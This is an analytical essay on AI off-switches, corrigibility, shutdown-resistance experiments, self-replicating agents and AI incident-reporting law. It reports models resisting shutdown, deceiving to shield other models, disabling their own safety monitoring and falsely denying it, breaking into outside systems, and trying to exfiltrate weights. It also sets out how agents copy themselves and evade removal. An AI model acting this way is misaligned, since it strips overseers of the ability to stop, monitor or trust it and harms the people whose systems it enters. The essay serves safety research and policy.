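*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason not to disable its off switch. In the paper's model, a robot considering an action can take it at once, bypassing human oversight; propose it and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot aims to do what is good for the person but is unsure what that is.

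Suppose the robot thinks its action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-20) = 4$$

on average. If the robot waits, a perfect overseer allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, so waiting is worth

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$$

The robot does better by leaving the switch alone and waiting for the overseer's decision, because that decision gives it information it didn't have. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives when the overseer always decides correctly, and is strictly better when the robot also thinks the action could be either good or bad.

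Real overseers make mistakes. If the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

$$0.8(1-e) \times 10 + 0.2e \times (-20) = 8 - 12e$$

This is more than 4 only when $e$ is below one third. With a worse overseer, a robot that cares only about the person's good would do better to bypass the switch. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give its passenger an off switch.

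The limit also depends on how confident the robot is. With the same payoffs, it falls quickly as the robot becomes surer that its action is good:

| Chance the action is bad | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect overseer | Highest overseer error rate at which waiting is still better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

At 1%, the overseer would have to be right more than 98% of the time, which is difficult for someone reading alerts at night. The robot may also be wrongly confident, and then it bypasses the switch when people need it. Making the robot less certain helps only up to a point. A robot that is too unsure asks so often that it is no longer useful, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out.

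The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Russell co-wrote both papers. In the 2024 paper's example, an assistant has code that would delete files the user no longer wants. The code is equally likely to suit the old or the new version of the user's operating system. Only the user knows which version the computer has, and only the assistant knows which one the code suits.

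| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has the old version | +3 | −5 (it crashes) |
| Computer has the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best policy is to refuse on an old computer and agree on a new one, for an average value of (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs old-version code without asking and waits only with new-version code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So under the best available plan, the assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational and shares its interests. In this example, the user and the assistant could tell each other what they know. But Garber and colleagues prove that limited communication, or giving the user more information, can make the assistant defer less. This is a serious limitation for AI agents, which may have read thousands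 of pages of logs that their overseer has not.

### Designing a machine that accepts correction

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. It has to tolerate their attempts to change it or turn it off, and it must not deceive or manipulate them. It should also repair its safety measures if they break, or at least report the fault, and any new systems it builds must be correctable too.

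They tested this idea on an agent with a shutdown button. The obvious design rewards the agent for its work until someone presses the button, and for shutting down after that. The second reward is hard to set. Suppose the agent's work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The agent can talk people out of pressing, which cuts the chance to 10%, or provoke them, which raises it to 90%. Either one reduces the value of its work by 1.

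If the reward for shutting down is 5, leaving people alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 to the agent, and talking them out of pressing the button is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.6. The agent therefore has a reason to manipulate people into leaving it on. If the reward is 15, leaving them alone is worth 12.5 and provoking them is worth 14.4, so the agent has a reason to behave alarmingly until someone presses the button. If the reward is exactly 10, the agent gains nothing from either kind of manipulation.

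Matching the two rewards in this way is called utility indifference. It removes the reason to manipulate, but an indifferent agent also loses nothing if its shutdown button breaks, so it has no reason to repair the button or to give one to the systems it builds. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements. They also rejected simply penalizing deception, because the agent would then have a reason to look for kinds of deception the penalty didn't cover.

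A later theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad sets out, makes the problem more general. If an agent's preferences satisfy six assumptions, the agent will try to stop anyone pressing the shutdown button whenever it prefers what it expects to happen without a press. If it prefers what it expects to happen after shutdown, it will press the button itself. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

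Thorstad thinks this assumption fails for an agent that cares about people's wishes, and compares such an agent to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. An urgent request to stop is also evidence that something is badly wrong, which should change what the agent expects to happen if it continues. This reply seems right for an agent that already respects people's wishes, but it offers little help when training has failed to produce such an agent, which is when people most need the switch.

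Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), propose changing the agent's goal so that it aims to be shut down. If such a system escaped people's control, it would turn itself off instead of harming them. It would also have a reason to provoke people into pressing the button, as in the example with a reward of 15, though Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem isn't very serious.

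In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues instead trained simple agents to have no preference about how long they run. The agents collected coins in a small grid, and could make the game longer by moving onto a button. After training, they chose almost at random between a short game and a long one, but collected nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they got. Thorstad objects that this wastes useful work, since a longer game often has more coins. That is a real drawback for an agent that must decide for itself how long to keep working, but it matters less where the operator decides, as with most agents now in use.

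### Tests of whether models comply

Nobody designed current language models around these theories, so researchers have to test whether the models resist shutdown. In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

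According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers added that Grok 4 should comply even if this left its task unfinished, it still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate fell to 2% only when they told it that shutdown overrode everything else.

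Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* argues that the original instructions were unclear. The company's interpretability team read the reasoning of its own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the same test and concluded that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. The team found that the model stopped resisting once the prompt gave shutdown priority. According to Thorstad, three leading models also stopped resisting when the team told them that they were about to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. That message should have made a model trying to survive resist more.

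These results are good evidence against a survival instinct, but they are less reassuring about whether people can stop a model. An agent that keeps running to finish its work does the same damage as one that is trying to survive, and operators will sometimes forget to mention shutdown in the prompt. Still, Thorstad is right that this was one artificial task in which continuing harmed nobody, and that Grok 4 was the only model that kept resisting after a clear instruction.

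### Results from 2026

An agent shouldn't obey every request to stop that it reads, because an attacker might hide one in a web page to interrupt a company's agent. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) therefore let agents check whether a request carried their real operator's digital signature. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, inserting a request to stop into recordings of agents at work and noting how the model responded.

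With the signature check available, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The rate was 1.4% in tests on recordings of real developers' work. Failing to comply could mean refusing, postponing or carrying on.

The researchers also ran two smaller experiments without the check. In one, the request arrived as plain text that the model could not verify. In the other, they hid a fake request in a file or other data that the agent read during its work, where the right response was to ignore it. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2:

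| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no check | Stopped for a hidden fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

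Without the check, a model that complies readily can also be easy for an outsider to stop, as Gemini was. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the fake requests but also almost a quarter of the genuine ones. With the check, it stopped every time. This supports Google DeepMind's view that much apparent resistance comes from an unclear situation. It also suggests that giving operators a way to prove who they are would be a fairly easy fix.

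The check doesn't prevent every failure. In the recordings of real work, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. These failures made up a little under 1% of all the tests in that setting. Some of these models agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, apparently by mistake. Others put the task first. When told that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

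In the runs without the check, 77% of the failures were silent, meaning the model kept working without refusing or postponing. An operator watching only for refusals would have missed these silent failures.

Even a small failure rate matters when there are many agents. If an operator told 10,000 agents to stop and 0.3% didn't, 30 would keep working. The operator could then end those runs from outside, unless the agents had interfered with the means of doing so. Biyani and colleagues didn't test for such interference, or for whether an agent would try to keep people from asking it to stop. The models they studied are no longer the newest, and later models may not do better.

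Models may also protect each other. The OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026) summarises a study in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and other models used deception to keep other AI systems from being shut down, although nobody had told them to. If this also happens outside experiments, it would be a problem for companies that use one model to monitor another.

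### When agents weaken the monitoring

An off switch only helps if someone knows when to use it. On October 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). In both cases the agent had treated a routine instruction as permission to make the change, and one agent later falsely denied making it.

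OpenAI said the cause could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent keeps pursuing its task and removes whatever is in the way, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. The false denial is harder to explain this way, although models also make false statements about their own work for ordinary reasons, such as hallucination. Agents shouldn't have the access they would need to change their own monitoring, and a company can enforce that without understanding why an agent would try to change it.

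OpenAI found out about both cases, so the monitoring as a whole had not failed. But a lack of alerts can mean either that a monitor has found nothing or that it has been disabled. Companies can tell which by regularly sending the monitor a harmless test case that it should flag, using a system the agents can't reach.

### Legal duties to keep a stop function

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people's credit, to design them so that a person can oversee them. Where appropriate, this person must be able to halt the system in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. The "safe state" matters for cases like the half-moved database. But the article covers particular high-risk uses, not every general-purpose model, and it gives the button to the organisation using the system, not to a regulator.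 It also isn't in force yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others.

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The bill would cover systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing, if a company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down.

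The company would also have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of them. If the department found that an incident had occurred, it could order the company to act, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the department would have five days to answer, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, which is about two weeks' revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

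The bill defines an incident broadly. Ten deaths or $100 million of damage would count, but so would sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding an action from a monitor, or any "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. Such a scenario requires no minimum harm, so an agent that wiped a company's database against instructions could qualify. The main limit on the department's power is that its response must be proportionate to the incident.

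The bill has a large gap, however, because it excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began in a test and used a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill might not apply to the incident its sponsors were responding to. It might still apply, because it defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, and because about 5% of the agents ran on a public model. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a law meant for such cases shouldn't depend on how a court reads that phrase.

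Federal orders would also come too late for fast attacks. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and under the bill it could then have waited until August 4 to report it. The company can act within minutes, so the duty to keep a working stop function is probably more useful than the power to order its use. However, OpenAI chose not to stop the test that its staff looked into on June 27.

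In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted it passed before the current Congress ended.

### The cost of stopping

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reported concerns about how an ordered shutdown of a model would affect businesses that rely on it. Those concerns are reasonable, because if a hospital uses a model to sort urgent cases, switching it off could delay treatment.

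Suppose that stopping a service for a day costs everyone involved $1 million in total, and that leaving it on during a real failure would cause $50 million of harm. If an alarm has a probability $p$ of being real, stopping is worth it when

$$p \times 50 > 1$$

or when $p$ is above 2%. On these invented figures, people should stop the service even if 97 alarms out of 100 are false.

If a shutdown would cost the company that runs the service the whole $1 million, but the company would pay for only $5 million of the harm, it saves money by waiting until the alarm is 20% likely to be real. This is a good argument for a legal duty to stop the service. An official with the power to order a shutdown may instead order one too readily, since the official would probably be blamed for a disaster but wouldn't pay for an unnecessary outage.

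A tested backup changes the figures more than either kind of pressure does. If customers can switch to an older model or to trained staff, and this cuts the cost of stopping from $1 million to $100,000, stopping is worth it if the alarm has more than a 0.2% chance of being real. Suspending one account or disabling one ability is even cheaper, but helps only if people know where the fault is.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* addresses some of this. When writing the rules, the department would have to consider graduated measures, including a move to a backup or an earlier version, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The section on emergency orders doesn't repeat the requirement to consider critical infrastructure. It calls for a response proportionate to the incident and requires the company to tell users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them. Such a notice would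 be of little use to a hospital without a backup. A hospital that has practised working without the model could switch over when the notice arrived, and could tell the department in advance how long it could manage.

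## Whether an AI system could spread and survive by itself

OpenAI was able to stop its agents in July 2026 because it had started them on its own computers. If a system kept copying itself to other people's machines, no single person or organization could shut down all the copies.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts an agent as self-replicating only if the replica is complete, with its own weights and the software around them. To spread and survive as a complete replica, a system would need a copy of its weights, computers to run them on (rented or stolen), the skill to install itself there, and a way to withstand efforts to remove it. Models with open weights already meet the first requirement. Researchers have repeatedly measured how well models can install themselves, but they know very little about whether the copies would survive efforts to remove them.

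### Early tests of the separate steps

Sid Black and colleagues at AISI published *RepliBench* in April 2025. It has 20 groups of tasks covering four abilities: obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights, installing the model on new computers, and keeping it there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model they tested, scored above 50% in 15 of the groups when a task counted as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded. Models could rent cloud computers and take weights protected by simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks some providers require and to set up copies that would last.

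If the ten allowed attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, a 50% score means a success rate of only about 7% per attempt. An agent that had to complete four such steps, each on the first try, would succeed in about one in 50,000 runs (0.067⁴). With ten tries at each step, it would succeed in about 6% of runs (0.5⁴). The agent's chance of success therefore depends heavily on whether a failed attempt gets it caught or only delays it.

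In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that agents built on two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, had produced a separate running copy of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials respectively. In a larger study in 2025, 11 of 32 systems succeeded at least some of the time, including one with only 14 billion parameters.

The main objection is that the set-up supplied the hardest parts. As Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the agents had direct access to the place they were copying to. They also already had their own weights. The agents only had to install software, which takes real work but doesn't amount to escaping.

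### Breaking in and copying in one run

Air and colleagues work at Palisade Research, which also ran the 2025 shutdown tests. They put the missing step back by making the agent break into the target machine before it could install anything there. These are some of their results:

| Model | Weights it copied | Runs in which it refused | Working copies, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 6% |
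| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 10% | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 56% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 62% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 19% | 33% |

The closed models had no access to their own weights, so the 81% measures how often Claude Opus 4.6 installed another developer's model. The last row is more worrying because Qwen3.6-27B, a small open model that runs on a single data-centre graphics processor (GPU), copied itself as often as GPT-5.4 copied Qwen.

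In a separate trial, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to others in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy launching the next. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes and needed no human help after the first prompt. If each copy succeeds 33% of the time, about 4% of attempts should complete all three steps. One completed chain is therefore good evidence that this is possible, but weak evidence of how often it would happen.

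The targets were easy to attack. Each had one simple weakness, login details stored within reach and a suitable GPU, and none had the defences of a real company. The prompt also told the agent where to find its target. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding GPU machines that are both reachable and weakly protected. For the number of copies to grow, each copy has to produce more than one new copy on average before someone removes it. At a 33% success rate, each would have to find more than three such machines on average before its removal.

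Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested an AI agent that had to find its own way through a network. The agent was a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop them by repairing the weaknesses those attacks exploit. This worm used an open model to work out an attack for each machine. In 15 week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, it copied itself to 20.4 machines on average, and the longest chain of copies was seven generations. It also read public advisories during the runs and used them to exploit three weaknesses disclosed after its model's training had ended.

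The researchers deliberately put known weaknesses on the network, so this is not the success rate to expect in a well-run company. Many of the copies were also on machines too weak to run the language model, and sent their queries to an infected machine with a GPU. Cleaning that machine would at least have interrupted the copies that relied on it.

### Smart ovens and television boxes

In October 2026, the Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman concluded in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from replicating on cheap internet-connected devices. They expected small models to match the ability of GLM-5.2, a larger open model, by the end of the year if past progress continued.

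According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), GLM-5.2 was the only open-weights model tested that completed the whole copying cycle. In four of five trials, it reached all eight simulated Android devices in a network. But the devices had an entry point that required no login, and the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the devices were too small to run it. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, objected that the experiment involved no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that its designers had engineered it to succeed.

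Kurtzer is largely right about what the network trial showed. A directing model that stays on its own server has not copied itself, and switching off that server would stop the spread. But Zhou and Freeman stated these limits themselves and called the result an upper bound on real-world success. Their warning depends on combining separate results, including one in which a 26-billion-parameter model ran split across 15 television boxes.

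The model ran at 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, an agent that needed 100,000 tokens of reasoning to break into its next device would take three days. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kimwolf, an ordinary botnet (a network of hijacked devices), infected more than two million devices, and that a network of that size would have about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Renting that much computing power costs $100 to $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues give. AI agents spread across such a network could be very hard to remove and still not be able to do very much.

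### Whether models try to copy themselves

All these agents copied themselves because researchers told them to. Air and colleagues report that the success rate in AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but that AISI saw no models attempt self-replication spontaneously.

Other researchers have provoked such attempts. In a 2024 experiment, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to take its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. In a 2025 study by Boxuan Zhang and colleagues, more than half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of computers. An agent that has to keep a service running under heavy load has an ordinary reason to start more copies,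 so its replication is worrying if it ignores a limit on the number of copies.

A person can also release a self-copying agent on purpose, in which case it doesn't matter whether the agent would try to spread without being told to. This seems the more likely way for the spread to start, since criminals already release ordinary worms and every model that copied itself in Palisade's tests is free to download.

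### METR's case for a large population

METR examined the whole sequence in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) and found no decisive barrier to a very large population of agents outside anyone's control. It estimated that agents with 5% of the market in business email fraud would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That would pay for a lot of computing, which the agents could spread over many hidden sites. According to PulseAugur's summary, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR concluded that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut such sites down.

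The doubtful part is whether an AI system could earn enough money to keep itself running. Agents that relied on fraud would have to compete with human criminals who use the same models and already have bank accounts. A copy that rents a single GPU of the kind Qwen3.6-27B used, at $1 to $2 an hour, has to earn $24 to $48 a day to keep running, and more to pay for another copy. A copy on stolen computers pays no rent, but the owners can take the computers back.

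METR chose not to prioritise a specific test threshold for rogue replication because it considered general autonomy and the ability to adapt more important to measure. Developers have also given replication lower priority. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic removed autonomous replication from the capabilities that trigger its stronger safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up releases.

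Testing only for general autonomy made sense when replication looked like something only a very capable agent could do. The 2026 results weaken that argument, because a 27-billion-parameter model that is far from the strongest at general work completed the replication cycle on easy targets. A developer that tests only for general autonomy might therefore get no warning about replication.

METR's more recent *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of rogue deployments, in which agents run inside an AI company without its permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, the central finding was that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. Such an agent already has weights and computers nearby, so it doesn't have to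 meet the hardest requirements. But the company owns the machines and can cut their power once it discovers the deployment.

### Growth against removal

Whether a population of copies survives depends on two rates. Suppose each copy produces $r$ new copies a day on average, and people remove a fraction $d$ of the copies each day. Starting from $N_0$ copies, the number after $t$ days is

$$N(t) = N_0\,e^{(r-d)t}$$

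If copies last 8 days on average, $d$ is 1/8, or 0.125. The table starts with 100 copies and sets $r$ at 0.10, so each copy makes a new one about every ten days.

| Average time to removal | $d$ | $r - d$ | What the population does | Copies after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0.20 | −0.10 | Halves every 7 days | Fewer than 1 |
| 8 days | 0.125 | −0.025 | Halves every 28 days | 22 |
| 10 days | 0.10 | 0 | Stays level | 100 |
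| 20 days | 0.05 | 0.05 | Doubles every 14 days | About 2,000 |
| Never | 0 | 0.10 | Doubles every 7 days | About 40,000 |

Defenders can shrink a population of AI copies if they remove half of any batch in less time than the population would take to double unopposed, even if they find the other half slowly. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. If that applied here, and removal followed at once, any population that could double in under 10 days would grow. Zhou and Freeman expect their hypothetical device worm to double within days, and the owner of a television box is unlikely to notice an intruder faster than a company would.

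Nobody knows the real value of either rate. Palisade's copies took 30 to 60 minutes each, not counting the search for a suitable machine, which could easily take weeks. Guan and colleagues' worm spread from one machine to about 21 in a week ($r \approx 0.44$), but on a network full of planted weaknesses. It is also unclear how many reachable machines could run a useful model, and growth has to stop when those run out.

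The removal rate $d$ might also change a lot. It should rise once defenders have studied one copy, because they can then often recognise the others. An agent that can change its methods might lower it again. Copies could also evolve. Hintze (2026) found in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that small models can copy themselves with mutations and that selection then adapts them to narrow niches. But for a large model, replicating by teaching its offspring is still technically and economically infeasible. For now, adaptation would come mainly from the agent's reasoning, as it did in Guan and colleagues' experiment.

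### Spreading instructions without copying the model

Behaviour can also spread between agents that are already running. In 2024, Stav Cohen and colleagues demonstrated a piece of text whose instructions led AI email assistants to pass it on to one another, without transferring any model weights. The July message board worked in a broadly similar way, since agents that read it took up a plan that others had started.

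This kind of spread can be much faster, because a message is tiny compared with the roughly 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B's weights. It also involves no large file transfer that someone could notice. But it can reach only agents that somebody is already running, and those people can switch the agents off or block the channel. Removing a message doesn't help much if agents have saved it in their memories or reposted it elsewhere, so whoever cleans up has to check those places too.

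### What outsiders could see

Companies might not know about copies on other people's machines, or might not report them. *Signals in the Noise* lists 12 traces that outsiders could look for, and rates each on how feasible it is to collect and how much it would reveal. Conversation logs that users post publicly score high on both, but they are more likely to expose a misbehaving chatbot than a hidden population of copies. Unexpected connections or copies across infrastructure would reveal far more, but evidence of them is hard to collect unless a regulator can demand access to private records. Activity that never pauses for sleep is a weak sign because it is easy to imitate.

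*Signals in the Noise* argues that the most reliable thing to monitor is traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most capable models. This would work well for an agent that depends on a closed model, but it would miss the self-copying systems in the 2026 experiments, which ran open models on the machines they had taken over. The paper acknowledges that outsiders can see less as systems move from the cloud to local machines.

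On household devices, the copying itself is probably the best trace of an AI system that is spreading. A smart oven has no ordinary reason to send gigabytes of data to a television box. Stanciuc reports that internet providers could spot such transfers and quarantine the infected customers. Air and colleagues note that people move large models around data centres every day. The same transfer would therefore look normal there. Copies on GPU servers would be harder to detect and could spread faster than copies on cheap devices, which would be slow.

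### What would count as crossing the line

When *Signals in the Noise* appeared in June 2026, there was no confirmed real-world case of an AI system operating outside human control against which to check its methods. A single copy on a stolen server would be a serious incident, but it would not meet the break condition for autonomous spread. That would take evidence of all of the following:

- The copies run on weights they hold themselves, so that no company can stop them by closing an account.
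- Copies make further copies over several generations, with nobody choosing the targets or paying the bills.
- The population stays level or grows for weeks while competent people are trying to remove it.
- It recovers after defenders repair the weaknesses it first used.

It shouldn't matter whether a person released the first copy, because the condition is about whether anyone can remove the others. Air and colleagues' chain met the first requirement and part of the second, though only for three hops against prepared targets. Guan and colleagues' worm came closer to meeting the second requirement and showed some of the flexibility needed for the fourth.

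Researchers should test the third next, and could do so safely on an isolated network with ordinary company defences. One team would release the agent, another would try to remove it, and both would record the number of working copies each day. This would give the first direct measurement of $r$ and $d$ together. If the number kept rising after the defenders had learned what they were dealing with, that would be a strong reason to treat open models of that ability as able to spread and survive by themselves.

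## Whether outside authorities can still see and intervene

Developers hold most of the controls that work on current AI systems. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff could read their agents' logs and could have ended the runs, but nobody outside the company could do either. This is risky for everyone else, because a developer can lose more by stopping a model than by waiting. Outsiders therefore also need to learn of failures, be able to judge how serious they are, and have the power to compel the developer to respond.

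### Learning of a failure: the Medicare portal

Early on June 19, 2026, Canberra time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

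The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information, deleted anything or kept access. But the portal was one of several targets. OpenAI's models got into the systems of four Australian agencies that month, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026).

OpenAI's security team had documented the portal breach by August 12, during a review of billions of old runs begun after the Hugging Face attack. On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff saw it about 36 hours later in their daily check. They confirmed the weakness on September 15. The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. According to Bot Mutiny's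 *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until September 22.

Counting from the breach to the day the Prime Minister's office knew, the delay was

$$\underbrace{54}_{\text{until OpenAI found it}} + \underbrace{29}_{\text{until OpenAI reported it}} + \underbrace{9}_{\text{inside the government}} = 92 \text{ days}$$

OpenAI may have found the breach a little before August 12. If so, the first number is slightly too high and the second slightly too low.

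The 29-day delay is the hardest part to defend. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologizes for both the access and its response to it. The company had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, but it now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Waiting for the full facts is reasonable when an early report might be wrong, but Services Australia mainly needed to know that its server had a weakness. It couldn't start repairs until somebody told it, and in the meantime anyone else who found the weakness could have used it.

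Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). An official review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, called both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government's procedures, which work well for malicious hacking but not for an accident of this kind. Officials were unsure whether the incident was new in any important way, so nobody considered its wider implications early on.

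### What the reporting rules would have required

Two sets of rules already tell AI developers to report serious failures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The law counts four things as critical safety incidents:

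- Somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The law reserves "catastrophic" for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

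The Medicare breach fits none of these. Nobody was hurt, and nothing suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI. SB 53 would therefore not have required a report, and any report under it would have gone to California's government rather than Australia's.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closer. Companies that sign it, as OpenAI has, agree to send the EU's AI Office a first report within a set time of learning that their model was involved: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Code counts cyberattacks as cybersecurity breaches, so the five-day limit most naturally applies here, and it would have run out on August 17.

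It is doubtful that the Code covered this breach. A break-in that exposed no personal data may not be serious enough, and the AI Act, which the Code is based on, mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market, while this agent was internal. Even if the Code did apply, it would have required OpenAI to tell EU regulators, not the Australians whose server was open.

If a five-day rule had required OpenAI to tell the victim, the delay would have been 68 days instead of 92. Most of the delay would have remained because all these deadlines start at discovery, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach. OpenAI had something to report only because it reviewed its old runs. Under these rules, a company that never looks has less to disclose and apologise for, so a reporting duty works much better with a duty to search.

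Australia accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on November 10. One is to "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that officials will also look at options for a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that accepting the review creates no duty and sets no start date.

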